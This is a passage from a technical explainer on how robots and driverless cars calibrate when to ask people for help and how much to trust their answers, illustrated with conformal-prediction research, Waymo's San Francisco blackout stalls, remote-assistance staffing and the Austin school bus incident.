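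Einbinder and colleagues also ran an experiment with real human errors, using CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels, about 5% of which differed from the majority's, and tested whether the prediction sets contained the majority's label. With a 90% target, coverage was about 93%, a little less than in the invented case, probably because people tend to confuse things that also look alike to the model.

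### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose the designer saves time by showing labellers the model's first choice and asking them to correct it if necessary. In 20 of the 400 cases, the first choice is wrong but the labeller approves it. These wrong labels get low scores, whereas the right ones would have had some of the highest. The 361st score is now the one that would have been 341st with accurate labels, and coverage falls to about 85%, as low as the bound allows. The robot also asks for help less often, so it may appear to have improved.

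Einbinder and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with ten categories and 5% wrong labels. When the errors were spread evenly, coverage rose to about 94% for a model that knew the true probabilities. It also rose when the errors mixed up easily confused categories. But when labels of the rarest categories were swapped with those of the most common one, coverage fell below 90%. They compare this last case to medical data in which annotators mistake the few abnormal cases for normal ones. A robot's labellers could make the same mistake if "an option not listed here" is rarely the right answer and they get used to choosing a listed one.

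Numerical labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In the same paper's simulations, symmetric errors made the prediction intervals too wide, while errors that pulled every value towards the average made them too narrow. Someone who estimates gaps for a delivery robot and rarely gives an extreme answer would make the intervals too narrow.

Reviewing only the labels that the model rated unlikely removes the errors that made the robot cautious, but leaves those in which the labeller agreed with a wrong model. A random sample would reveal both kinds. Hiding the model's choice from labellers should prevent many errors of the second kind, which are the harmful ones.

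### Correcting the threshold

A designer who knows how labellers go wrong can correct the threshold without finding the individual errors. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) starts from the difference between the share of right options that score below the threshold and the share of given labels that do. In the invented case with 20 random errors, these shares are 94.7% and 90%. Apart from a small sampling term, coverage exceeds its target by this difference, or falls short of it if the difference is negative.

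The share of given labels below the threshold is visible in the data, but estimating the share of right options below it requires a table of how often each label stands for each true option. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the true option, not on the particular case. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated coverage, less a safety margin, reaches the target. Without the margin, the threshold in the invented case would be roughly the 343rd score instead of the 361st.

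Sesia and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H with between 500 and 9,500 calibration images, about 4.6% of them mislabelled. Ordinary calibration gave sets that were too large, however many images it used. The corrected sets kept their 90% coverage and became smaller as the number of images grew. Estimating the error rate from a small set of clean labels worked about as well as knowing it. A more rigorous version, which uses a confidence interval for the error rate, needed many clean labels before it helped much.

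A typical robot project has too little data to benefit from the correction. With 400 cases spread evenly over five options and 5% random errors, the safety margin is about nine percentage points, nearly twice what the correction could save. With 10,000 cases the margin falls to about two points, but labelling them would take more than 37 hours at the speed Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks. A second person could check all 400 labels in about an hour and a half. The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful for a planner like KnowNo, because an ambiguous instruction makes a wrong label more likely. It is more plausible for a robot that sorts parcels into fixed bins.

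*A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) corrects the scores using the level of label noise. On medical images, it reports much smaller prediction sets than earlier methods while keeping the required coverage.

### When people disagree and nobody is wrong

Some requests have no single right label, even after careful checking. If someone says "bring me something to drink", seven out of ten labellers may think of water and the other three of juice. A designer who takes a majority vote records "water" and discards the disagreement.

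Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured how this can affect coverage. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, choosing from 419 conditions, and often disagreed. The researchers calibrated the prediction sets on the top diagnosis from the combined rankings, with a coverage target of 73%. They then measured how much of the experts' combined opinion each set contained, giving partial credit to sets with only some of the plausible conditions. The average was 62%, and some sets left out conditions that experts considered highly plausible.

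Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws calibration labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. In the drink example, a draw would give "water" 70% of the time and "juice" 30%. With ten draws per photograph, average coverage of the experts' opinions reached the 73% target, and the average prediction set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

The guarantee that Stutz and colleagues prove depends on the number of draws per case. One draw gives the usual 1 − ε, but the result depends more on chance. Several draws make the result steadier, but the repeated cases are no longer exchangeable with the new one, and the proven guarantee drops to 1 − 2ε. For a robot with ε at 0.10, that is 80% instead of 90%. Coverage in their experiments still stayed close to 1 − ε, and a version that sets aside part of the calibration data brings the guarantee back to almost 1 − ε.

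This result seems to conflict with Einbinder and colleagues' finding that calibration on human labels makes sets too cautious, but the two studies differ in whose judgement they treat as the truth. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on an individual's labels and tested against the majority's, which vary less. Stutz and colleagues did the reverse.

A household robot serves individual users, whose wishes can differ from the majority's. Suppose that for 40% of instructions, three users in ten mean something other than what the majority means. If the robot's sets leave out the minority's option for half of those instructions, 6% of all requests lead to a set that lacks what the user wanted, even if every set contains the majority's choice. For questions about what users want, a designer could have several people label each case and use one person's answer, chosen at random. A majority vote makes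 more sense for questions of fact, such as whether a door was open, because disagreement about those comes from mistakes.

Later work has extended this approach. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes replacing the averaged quantities behind the 1 − 2ε guarantee with e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid when averaged. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) applies the sampling method to galaxies whose type is ambiguous. Neither paper tests a robot, and the approach still needs several opinions per case, at least at first.

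### Learning from occasional answers

A robot can also keep adjusting its threshold after it starts work, which helps if its surroundings or its user's habits change. But it learns the right action only when a person supplies the label. If people supply labels only when the robot asks, it gets none for decisions in which it was confident but wrong.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed a method for occasional labels called intermittent quantile tracking. When a label arrives, the robot changes its threshold q as follows:

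new q = q + (γ/p) × (miss − ε).

Here γ is the step size, p is the chance that a label would arrive at that moment, and "miss" is 1 if the set lacked the person's answer and 0 otherwise. Without a label, q stays the same. With γ at 0.02, ε at 0.10 and a label every time, a miss raises q by 0.018 and a hit lowers it by 0.002, so nine hits balance one miss. A label that had a one-in-ten chance of arriving counts ten times as much, to make up for similar moments when nobody answered.

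This weighting works only if p is above zero everywhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the person step in unprompted, with a 20% chance at each moment in their main experiments. If the user never does this, the robot would have to ask some questions at random when it is confident, and these would count toward its question budget.

The long-run miss rate approaches ε even if the person's behaviour changes, but the guarantee is weak for short runs. With scores between 0 and 1, a constant step of 0.05 and p at 0.2, the paper's formula allows the miss rate to differ from ε by up to 25 percentage points over 100 steps and 2.5 points over 1,000. The paper states this limit for every run, but it can hold only on average across the possible patterns of label arrival, because the threshold would never move in a run where no labels happened to arrive.

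Zhao and colleagues built the method into ConformalDAgger, a system for robots that learn by imitating an expert. The robot predicts its next movement with an interval around it, and asks the expert to take over when the interval becomes too wide. The system uses the expert's movements to adjust the interval immediately and later to help retrain the robot.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal partway through 15 rounds. With ConformalDAgger, the share of time in which the expert intervened rose from about 20% to 60% in the round when the goal changed. It stayed near 30% with a rival method, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its model disagree. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while the rival method's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. ConformalDAgger's final rate was still about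 twice the 10% that the researchers aimed for in their other experiments. When the expert kept the same goal, the methods performed about equally well.

Another test used a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard. A person first demonstrated straight strokes and then switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the arm asked for much more help after the switch, and once retrained, it made a clearer zigzag than with the method based on disagreement.

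These experiments assume that the person always responds when asked and always responds correctly. If some responses are wrong, the threshold adapts to the responses rather than to the true labels, and coverage can again fall by as much as the share of responses that are wrong. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to remove this loss for a related kind of continual calibration, but only if the error rate is known and every wrong label is equally likely.

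The robot also can't tell an expert who has changed their mind from one who has become careless. In both cases, the expert's answers stop matching the robot's predictions, so its intervals widen and it asks more often. If tiredness caused the errors, the extra questions could cause more. Questions with known answers, like those used to estimate η, would help a designer tell the two cases apart.

### Learning what people consider unsafe

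Labelling the right action takes effort, and sometimes a person can say only that the robot is doing something wrong. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask people to watch a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stop any that become unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at each stop. In later runs, it gives a warning when the robot comes too close to one of these states.

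Conformal prediction sets the distance at which the system warns, so that on average the system misses at most a share ε of unsafe runs. The method reuses the stored states instead of requiring a separate calibration set, which helps when failures are rare. By the usual counting rule, nine stopped runs are enough for an ε of 0.10. But the guarantee does not limit false alarms, and with so few examples the warning zone may cover much of what the robot normally does.

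Feldman and colleagues used people's labels on videos to predict when a drone would miss a gate. They also had a drone switch to a backup mode after a warning, and reported that this made its controller safer in 30 test flights across six navigation tasks. The guarantee covers only the original controller up to the warning, so it doesn't ensure that the backup mode will prevent an accident.

The guarantee also assumes that the observer stops every unsafe run. If observers overlook 10% of them and ε is 0.10, the system is guaranteed to warn in only 81% of unsafe runs (0.9 × 0.9), because the overlooked runs may look nothing like the stored ones. Stopping too early does less harm, since it mainly makes the system more cautious. A designer could therefore tell observers to stop a run when in doubt, and have a second person watch a random sample of the runs that nobody stopped.

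## Planning for late and missing answers

The bounds so far assume that every question gets an answer. To drop this assumption, a designer needs the no-answer rate ν, the share of questions that nobody answers before the deadline. A robot that asks on a share a of its decisions runs out of time on a share aν of them. Therefore

success in time ≥ 1 − ε − aη − aν,

where η is still the share of wrong answers among those given. In the earlier test with 150 planted questions, 12 got no reply, so ν is 8%. With ε at 0.10, an ask rate of 30% and η at 5%, the guarantee falls from 88.5% to 86.1%. If the 18 people who said "I don't know" also left the robot stuck, ν is 20% and the guarantee is 82.5%. For a task with several questions, the designer subtracts ν times the average number of questions.

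The no-answer rate depends on the deadline. The invented robot at the lift had a 64% chance of getting no help within ten minutes, 26% within half an hour and 7% within an hour. At an ask rate of 30%, these deadlines lower the guarantee by about 19, 8 and 2 percentage points. A longer deadline gives a higher figure but a weaker guarantee, because it allows the robot more time to get help.

A robot that waits safely has neither made an error nor completed its task, so a designer should state separate limits for errors and unfinished tasks. In the example with ν at 8%, the robot does the wrong thing in at most 11.5% of cases (ε + aη) and fails to finish because no answer comes in at most 2.4% (aν). Using separate limits makes sense only if waiting is harmless, which it isn't for a car in the middle of a junction.

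### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

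At a conference with California's regulator in January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars and the timeline, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed some of the figures in a filing. According to Waymo (2026), some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to respond. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

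Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. But more than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the cars made at most about 23 long stops at dark signals for every 100 dark signals they crossed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to confuse stops with cars when it reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

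The city described the consequences in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars that blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its work:

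- At about 2.20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation found a car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 pm met a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A crew on its way to another fire, reported at 5.32 pm, found a car blocking the whole street. At 5.53 pm, a dispatcher was still on hold to Waymo.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well. But the hotline had failed before without a citywide power cut. SFMTA describes an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response.

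The city cautions that its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Its timeline still suggests that the backlog was not the only problem. The car at the substation was already in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because ending new trips doesn't free a car that is already stuck. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that the mayor had called the company to ask it to remove the cars.

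Outside experts offered other explanations before Waymo published its figures. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the agents. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. The order in which agents answered may have mattered, because some robotaxis were blocking others and a blocked car could not move until the one ahead was cleared.

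Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its own cars completed every ride that day. Those cars had driver assistance and a person at the wheel who could decide at once whether to cross, so their record is weak evidence of how a driverless fleet would perform.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. The company told the city hearing in March 2026 that it had increased training for hotline staff and created a triage system. San Francisco wants more, and has asked regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with the city and update as their fleets grow.

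### Why the questions come together

A company that staffs for average demand relies on its robots needing help at different times. One car needs help with roadworks and another with a badly parked lorry, and the two requests rarely coincide. In a power cut, every car in the area meets the same problem at once, so the ask rate rises for all of them, and the resulting queue raises the no-answer rate too.

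The guaranteed success rate falls by the share of decisions on which the robot asks for help multiplied by the share of its questions that go unanswered, so the loss can grow very quickly when both rise. A robot that asks on 2% of decisions on normal days and gets no answer to 1% of its questions loses 0.02 percentage points. If it asks on 60% of decisions in an emergency and half the questions go unanswered, it loses 30 points. When emergencies account for one decision in 200, the average loss is still only 0.17 points, so a yearly success rate would hide the problem almost completely.

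The miss rate ε becomes unreliable at the same time. Calibration cases recorded on days with working traffic lights don't guarantee that ε holds when the lights are out. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that its cars use conformal prediction, but any threshold tuned on ordinary days has this weakness. The cars at least erred on the side of asking, whereas a robot that became confident in the wrong option would not ask for help.

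Marking a blacked-out area deals with the shared cause, so one person's decision replaces hundreds of separate questions. But if someone marks the wrong area, or the extra context makes cars proceed too readily at one kind of junction, many cars could make the same mistake at once. Having two or three people check the decision would take far less work than answering every car, so a second opinion is probably worthwhile.

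### How many questions 70 agents can answer

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The company does not publish how long a request takes. At an assumed 30 seconds each, one agent can answer 120 requests an hour and 70 agents can answer 8,400, or 2.8 per car. A queue therefore grows if each car asks more often than about every 21 minutes. If requests took two minutes, the limit would be about every 86 minutes.

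The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then the cars spend much of their time standing still. With 140 answers a minute for 3,000 cars, each car gets at most one answer every 21.4 minutes on average. Cars that needed an answer after every five minutes of driving would wait about 16 minutes for each one, while cars that needed one only after every 30 minutes of driving would hardly wait at all.

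A smaller part of the fleet can also overwhelm the agents if its requests come close together. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, 70 free agents would have answered 280 within two minutes. The other 549 would have waited longer, the last for about six minutes. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that no other city needs agents and that all 70 can do the work, when some belong to a team that deals with collisions and the police.

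These staffing figures date from February 2026, and the fleet has spread since. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service at the start of September and notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. If the fleet had doubled with no extra agents, a queue would form once each car requested help more often than about every 43 minutes. A company can avoid this by hiring more agents or building cars that need help less often, but outsiders can't tell from the number of cities which it has done.

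### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none would reveal how often their vehicles need help, which is the figure missing from the capacity calculation. At the city's hearing, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of operators to cars or say when it would increase its capacity, although it had published its number of agents two weeks earlier.

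People have drawn too much from the ratio of agents to cars alone. Human Progress, in *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, argues that it proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. At full capacity, each car would get 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour, so the agents clearly can't be driving the cars. But if each request took 30 seconds, every car could still ask for help nearly three times an hour. The same page says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. With requests of the same length, that ratio would let each car ask every 90 seconds.

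The companies were more open about network delay, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. The table gives the one-way figures from the inquiry.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
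| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but adds that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Delay matters less for a car that has already stopped and requested help than for one that somebody is steering remotely. A quarter of a second each way is less than 2% of an assumed 30-second request, whereas the queue in San Francisco lasted minutes. Network delay matters more when the scene is changing, because the agent may approve a gap that has already closed.

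About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the company requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office treats this as a safety risk. It could affect η if agents misjudge the road rules where the cars drive, but the inquiry did not compare their error rate with that of the other agents. Having centres far apart may lower the no-answer rate, since a power cut in one place is unlikely to stop them all. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* quotes Waymo's description of its four centres as "geographically redundant". In San Francisco, the agents still had power, but there were too few of them.

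### What to do without an answer

A robot whose deadline passes has four main options.

| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | The robot is out of the way and the task isn't urgent | It blocks people, or the answer is out of date when it arrives |
| Ask someone else | Another person can see the problem and knows enough | The same event keeps both people busy |
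| Move to a safe stop | The robot knows a safe place and can get there alone | It needs help to reach the place |
| Act on the best guess | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo | An unfinished task becomes a harmful one |

**Asking someone else.** If two helpers each miss 10% of questions independently, both will miss 1%. But if half of each helper's misses happen in emergencies when neither can answer, the robot gets no answer to about 5.3%. A second helper is therefore most useful if their workload doesn't depend on the first one's. San Francisco's firefighters became Waymo's second helpers without agreeing to it, while they were answering 58% more calls than on an average day.

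**Moving to a safe stop.** Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Several companies told Markey that their cars often pull over if they can't reach an operator in time. His office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without guidance. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and that a car hasn't met that minimum if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. A car could avoid part of the problem by asking for help before it enters a junction, while it can still pull over.

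Remote staff could also move a stuck vehicle. Tesla told Markey that its operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances but have never done so in service on US roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Moving a car takes more of an operator's attention than answering a yes-or-no question, so it would lengthen the queue during a surge in requests.

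**Acting on the best guess.** If the robot acts on its first choice when no answer comes, and that choice is right for a share g of the unanswered questions, the guarantee falls by aν(1 − g) instead of aν. With g at 60% in the first example, the loss shrinks from 2.4 to about 1 percentage point, but the limit on wrong actions rises from 11.5% to 12.5%. That increase is worth accepting when the robot is choosing a mug, but not when it is choosing what to put in a microwave. The designer has to measure g on unanswered questions, since those from an emergency may be much harder than the rest.

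Waymo's changes move its cars somewhat in this direction. The cars now have more information about a power cut and should cross dark junctions "more decisively", which reduces the number of questions they ask when agents have the least time to answer. Whether crossing without confirmation is safe depends on how often the cars are wrong when they do it, which a count of successful crossings doesn't show.

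### Planning around who is likely to answer

A robot can also go unanswered less often by choosing a route past people who tend to respond. Rosenthal and colleagues' planning model, described earlier, gives each person a location, an availability, an accuracy and a penalty for asking them. If someone responds 70% of the time and 90% of their answers are right, the robot has a 63% chance of getting a right answer, a 7% chance of a wrong one and a 30% chance of none. The planner weighs these outcomes against the length of each route and the robot's uncertainty about where it is. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action it can without help and does not ask the same person again.

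The model penalizes the robot for a question only if the person answers, on the grounds that people don't mind requests they ignore. This encourages the robot to try people who are seldom there. In the earlier test problem, guessing earns 5 points on average, and following a helper with a 5% error rate earns 8. With no penalty for unanswered questions, asking raises the average score however rarely the helper responds. If each unanswered question lost the robot one point for wasted time, asking would be worthwhile only when the helper responds at least a quarter of the time (assuming that silence tells the robot nothing about its location).

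In simulation, a robot using Rosenthal and colleagues' method had to learn how available two helpers were while it did its task. Over 10,000 runs it earned an average of 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the helpers' true availability from the start and 4.7 for one that simply followed its current best plan. The researchers still prefer their method because the simpler robot did very badly whenever it first chose the path with the less available helper. Learning took 1,000 to 2,000 runs, and the estimates could remain slightly wrong because a robot that is unsure of its location can't tell which helper failed to answer, so it attributes the missing answer partly to each.

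They also applied the model to a map of part of their own building, with 37 offices and availability data from a survey of occupants. The planner chose a longer route past people who were more often in their offices. Availability can therefore change which route makes sense, but no robot drove the route, so the test didn't measure how many more tasks would succeed.

A robot that has reached a place where it needs help still has to decide when to stop waiting for help there. Rosenthal and Veloso borrow a rule from the problem of whether to rent or buy skis. The robot waits at the lift for as long as it expects fetching someone from an office to take, then goes to fetch someone. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot gets help within about six, at most twice as long as if it had gone at once. They first tried modelling people's arrivals at the lift, but under that model the robot never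 left.

The rule doesn't require an estimate of how many people will come, which helps in an emergency, when figures from ordinary days no longer apply. It does require a realistic estimate of how long the alternative will take. If a recovery crew normally reaches a car in 20 minutes, the car's software should assume a longer wait during a power cut, when dozens of other cars may be waiting for the same crews.

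## Checking an answer before acting on it

An answer that arrives in time can still be wrong, and a robot that obeys it ignores what its own sensors detected. The robot could instead treat the answer as one piece of evidence, whose weight depends on how reliable the helper is and how sure the robot was beforehand. Whether the robot should act on the answer also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

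### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. It describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7.55 am, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars drove past the bus.

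The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The NTSB has not determined the cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* says the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24, so a final report is unlikely before 2027. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes to the board a conclusion it has not reached. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted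 the question, but the board's account gives only the order of events.

The agent's answer was wrong, but nobody has said publicly why. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. The office's concern about licences mainly involves Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out after the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second would probably not have hidden them. The board has not published what the agent saw or the car's level of confidence, so it is impossible to tell whether the car had strong evidence of its own and overrode it.

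### What the companies say about bad advice

Companies that run driverless vehicles say their vehicles don't follow advice blindly. In a letter to Senator Markey, Aurora (2026) wrote that its lorries follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility wrote that its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Motional and Nuro gave similar assurances. Waymo wrote that the car decides whether to use an agent's advice, and that the company checks in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office says all seven companies it questioned gave this assurance, although Tesla's letter doesn't explicitly promise to reject bad advice. The office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' claim.

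Most of these promises concern paths, but the Austin agent answered a factual question about a school bus. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the lane in Austin was clear, a similar check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong even if passing the bus was illegal, because the false answer changed which traffic rule applied.

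Zoox wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". A car can check guidance against reality only through its sensors and maps, so keeping this promise requires the car to rely on them over a person's answer in at least some disagreements.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an inquiry in November 2026 into whether a software fix from late 2025 worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off again before the fix because the software judged that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The recall report does not mention remote answers. NHTSA will also look for the causes of violations after the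 fix, so the January incident may come up, but the agent's answer is not the subject of the inquiry. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026.

### Weighing the answer against the robot's evidence

Suppose, with invented figures, that a stopped car is 97% sure that a bus's signals are on. An agent answers this kind of question correctly 95% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. In 10,000 such situations, the signals would be on in 9,700, and the agent would wrongly say "No" in 485 of them. The signals would be off in the other 300, and the agent would correctly say "No" in 285. Since 485 of the 770 "No" answers would be wrong, the probability that the signals are on after a "No" is still about 63%.

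The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the answer by the strength of the answer as evidence:

odds after "No" = (0.97 / 0.03) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 1.7, or a probability of 63%.

The agent is right 95% of the time overall, but the car is right in 97% of these cases, so the car is more likely to be right when they disagree. The table shows how the result changes with the reliability of each.

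| Car's probability that the signals are on | After "No", agent 90% accurate | After "No", agent 95% accurate | After "No", agent 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 97% | 78% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 91% | 67% |

Passing a bus whose signals are on could kill a child, while waiting needlessly delays some traffic. The car therefore has a much stronger reason to stay stopped at a 63% probability that the signals are on than it would if both mistakes were equally bad. Suppose that passing an active bus is, on average, 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. If a needless wait counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 630 units for driving on and 0.37 for waiting. Driving on would be better only if the probability that the signals are on were below about 0.1% (1 divided by 1,001). Every combination in the table gives a probability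 well above that, so the car should stay stopped in all of them.

With errors weighted this way, a single "No" from the 95% agent should let the car go only if the car's estimate of the probability was below about 1.9% before it asked. At 97% confidence, the car should stay stopped whatever the agent says, so asking once gains little. Watching for the bus to fold in its stop arms would work better. The recalled software made a similar weighting mistake, though no agent was involved, because it gave too much priority to keeping out of other vehicles' way.

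### Why the car's 97% has to be reliable

The calculation works only if a car that reports a probability of 97% is right in 97% of such cases. Raw scores from a perception model often don't match how often the model is right, and a coverage guarantee does not correct them. The designer has to compare the reported probabilities with what was true in recorded cases, preferably ones in which the car would ask for help.

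If the car reports 97% in a new city but the signals are on in only 60% of those cases, the true probability that they are on after a "No" is 7%. Given the stakes assumed above, the car should still wait. A robot with less at stake, such as one looking for the right storeroom, would overrule its helper in the same situation and be wrong 93% of the time.

The helper's error rate needs similar care, because one figure can combine two kinds of mistake. An agent who misses 10% of active signals but recognises 99% of inactive ones would answer 94.5% of test questions correctly if half the questions were about active signals and half about inactive ones. After a "No" from this agent, the probability that the signals are on is 77% rather than 63%. A designer who plants test questions, as described under "Measuring and reducing wrong or ambiguous answers", should therefore count the errors separately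 for each true answer.

This simple form of Bayes' rule also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's. Suppose instead that the car's 300 mistakes all come from reflections that look like flashing lights, and that the agent misreads every one of them the same way. If the agent is still right 95% of the time overall, its other 200 errors occur when the signals are on. Every "No" is then wrong. A "Yes" leaves the probability at about 97%, the same as before the car asked, whereas a "Yes" from an agent with independent errors would have raised it to 99.8%.

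### Asking a second person

Two independent agents who are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong in 0.25% of cases. A second "No" would lower the probability that the signals are on from 63% to 8%. It would take four "No" answers in total to bring it below 0.1%, the level at which the car should move.

Agents who see the same poor image do not make independent errors. Suppose that the image misleads everyone in 4% of cases, and that each agent otherwise errs about 1% of the time. Each agent is still wrong in about 5% of cases, but both are wrong in about 4%, which is 16 times as often as if their errors were independent. A second "No" therefore lowers the probability that the first was wrong only from 63% to 58%. More agents would hardly help, because the remaining doubt is about whether the image is misleading.

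Answers that agree may not corroborate each other if they come from the same source. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) deals with combining several views in human-robot collaboration while keeping track of where the evidence came from. A robot's designer can apply the idea by recording which camera, map or person each answer relied on, and counting several answers from the same source as little more than one.

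A second opinion is therefore worth more when it comes from another viewpoint. In Austin, that could have been a different camera on the car or a report from the bus. Koopman points out that Waymo could have avoided school buses by using online apps that track their locations. These apps can't show whether a bus's stop arms are out, but they aren't affected by glare on a camera.

Other drivers' behavior is weak evidence of whether a school bus's signals are on. Four cars had passed the Austin bus before the agent answered, even though its signals were on. In a statement to CBS News, Waymo's safety chief said human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around the district's school buses. The agent may not have considered the passing cars at all, but a car that uses traffic as evidence would have to allow for these violations.

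### Other ways to check

Different checks catch different mistakes, so the choice depends on what is likely to have gone wrong.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again in other words | Slips, misread questions | A poor image, a firm but false belief | More of the same person's time |
| Asking a second person | One person's slips or inattention | Faults in a shared image | Another person's time, a longer queue |
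| Reading the answer back | Slips, unintended consequences | A false belief | A few seconds, and people may confirm by habit |
| Requiring more evidence | Mistakes that another source would expose | Errors common to all the sources | Delay, more unfinished tasks |

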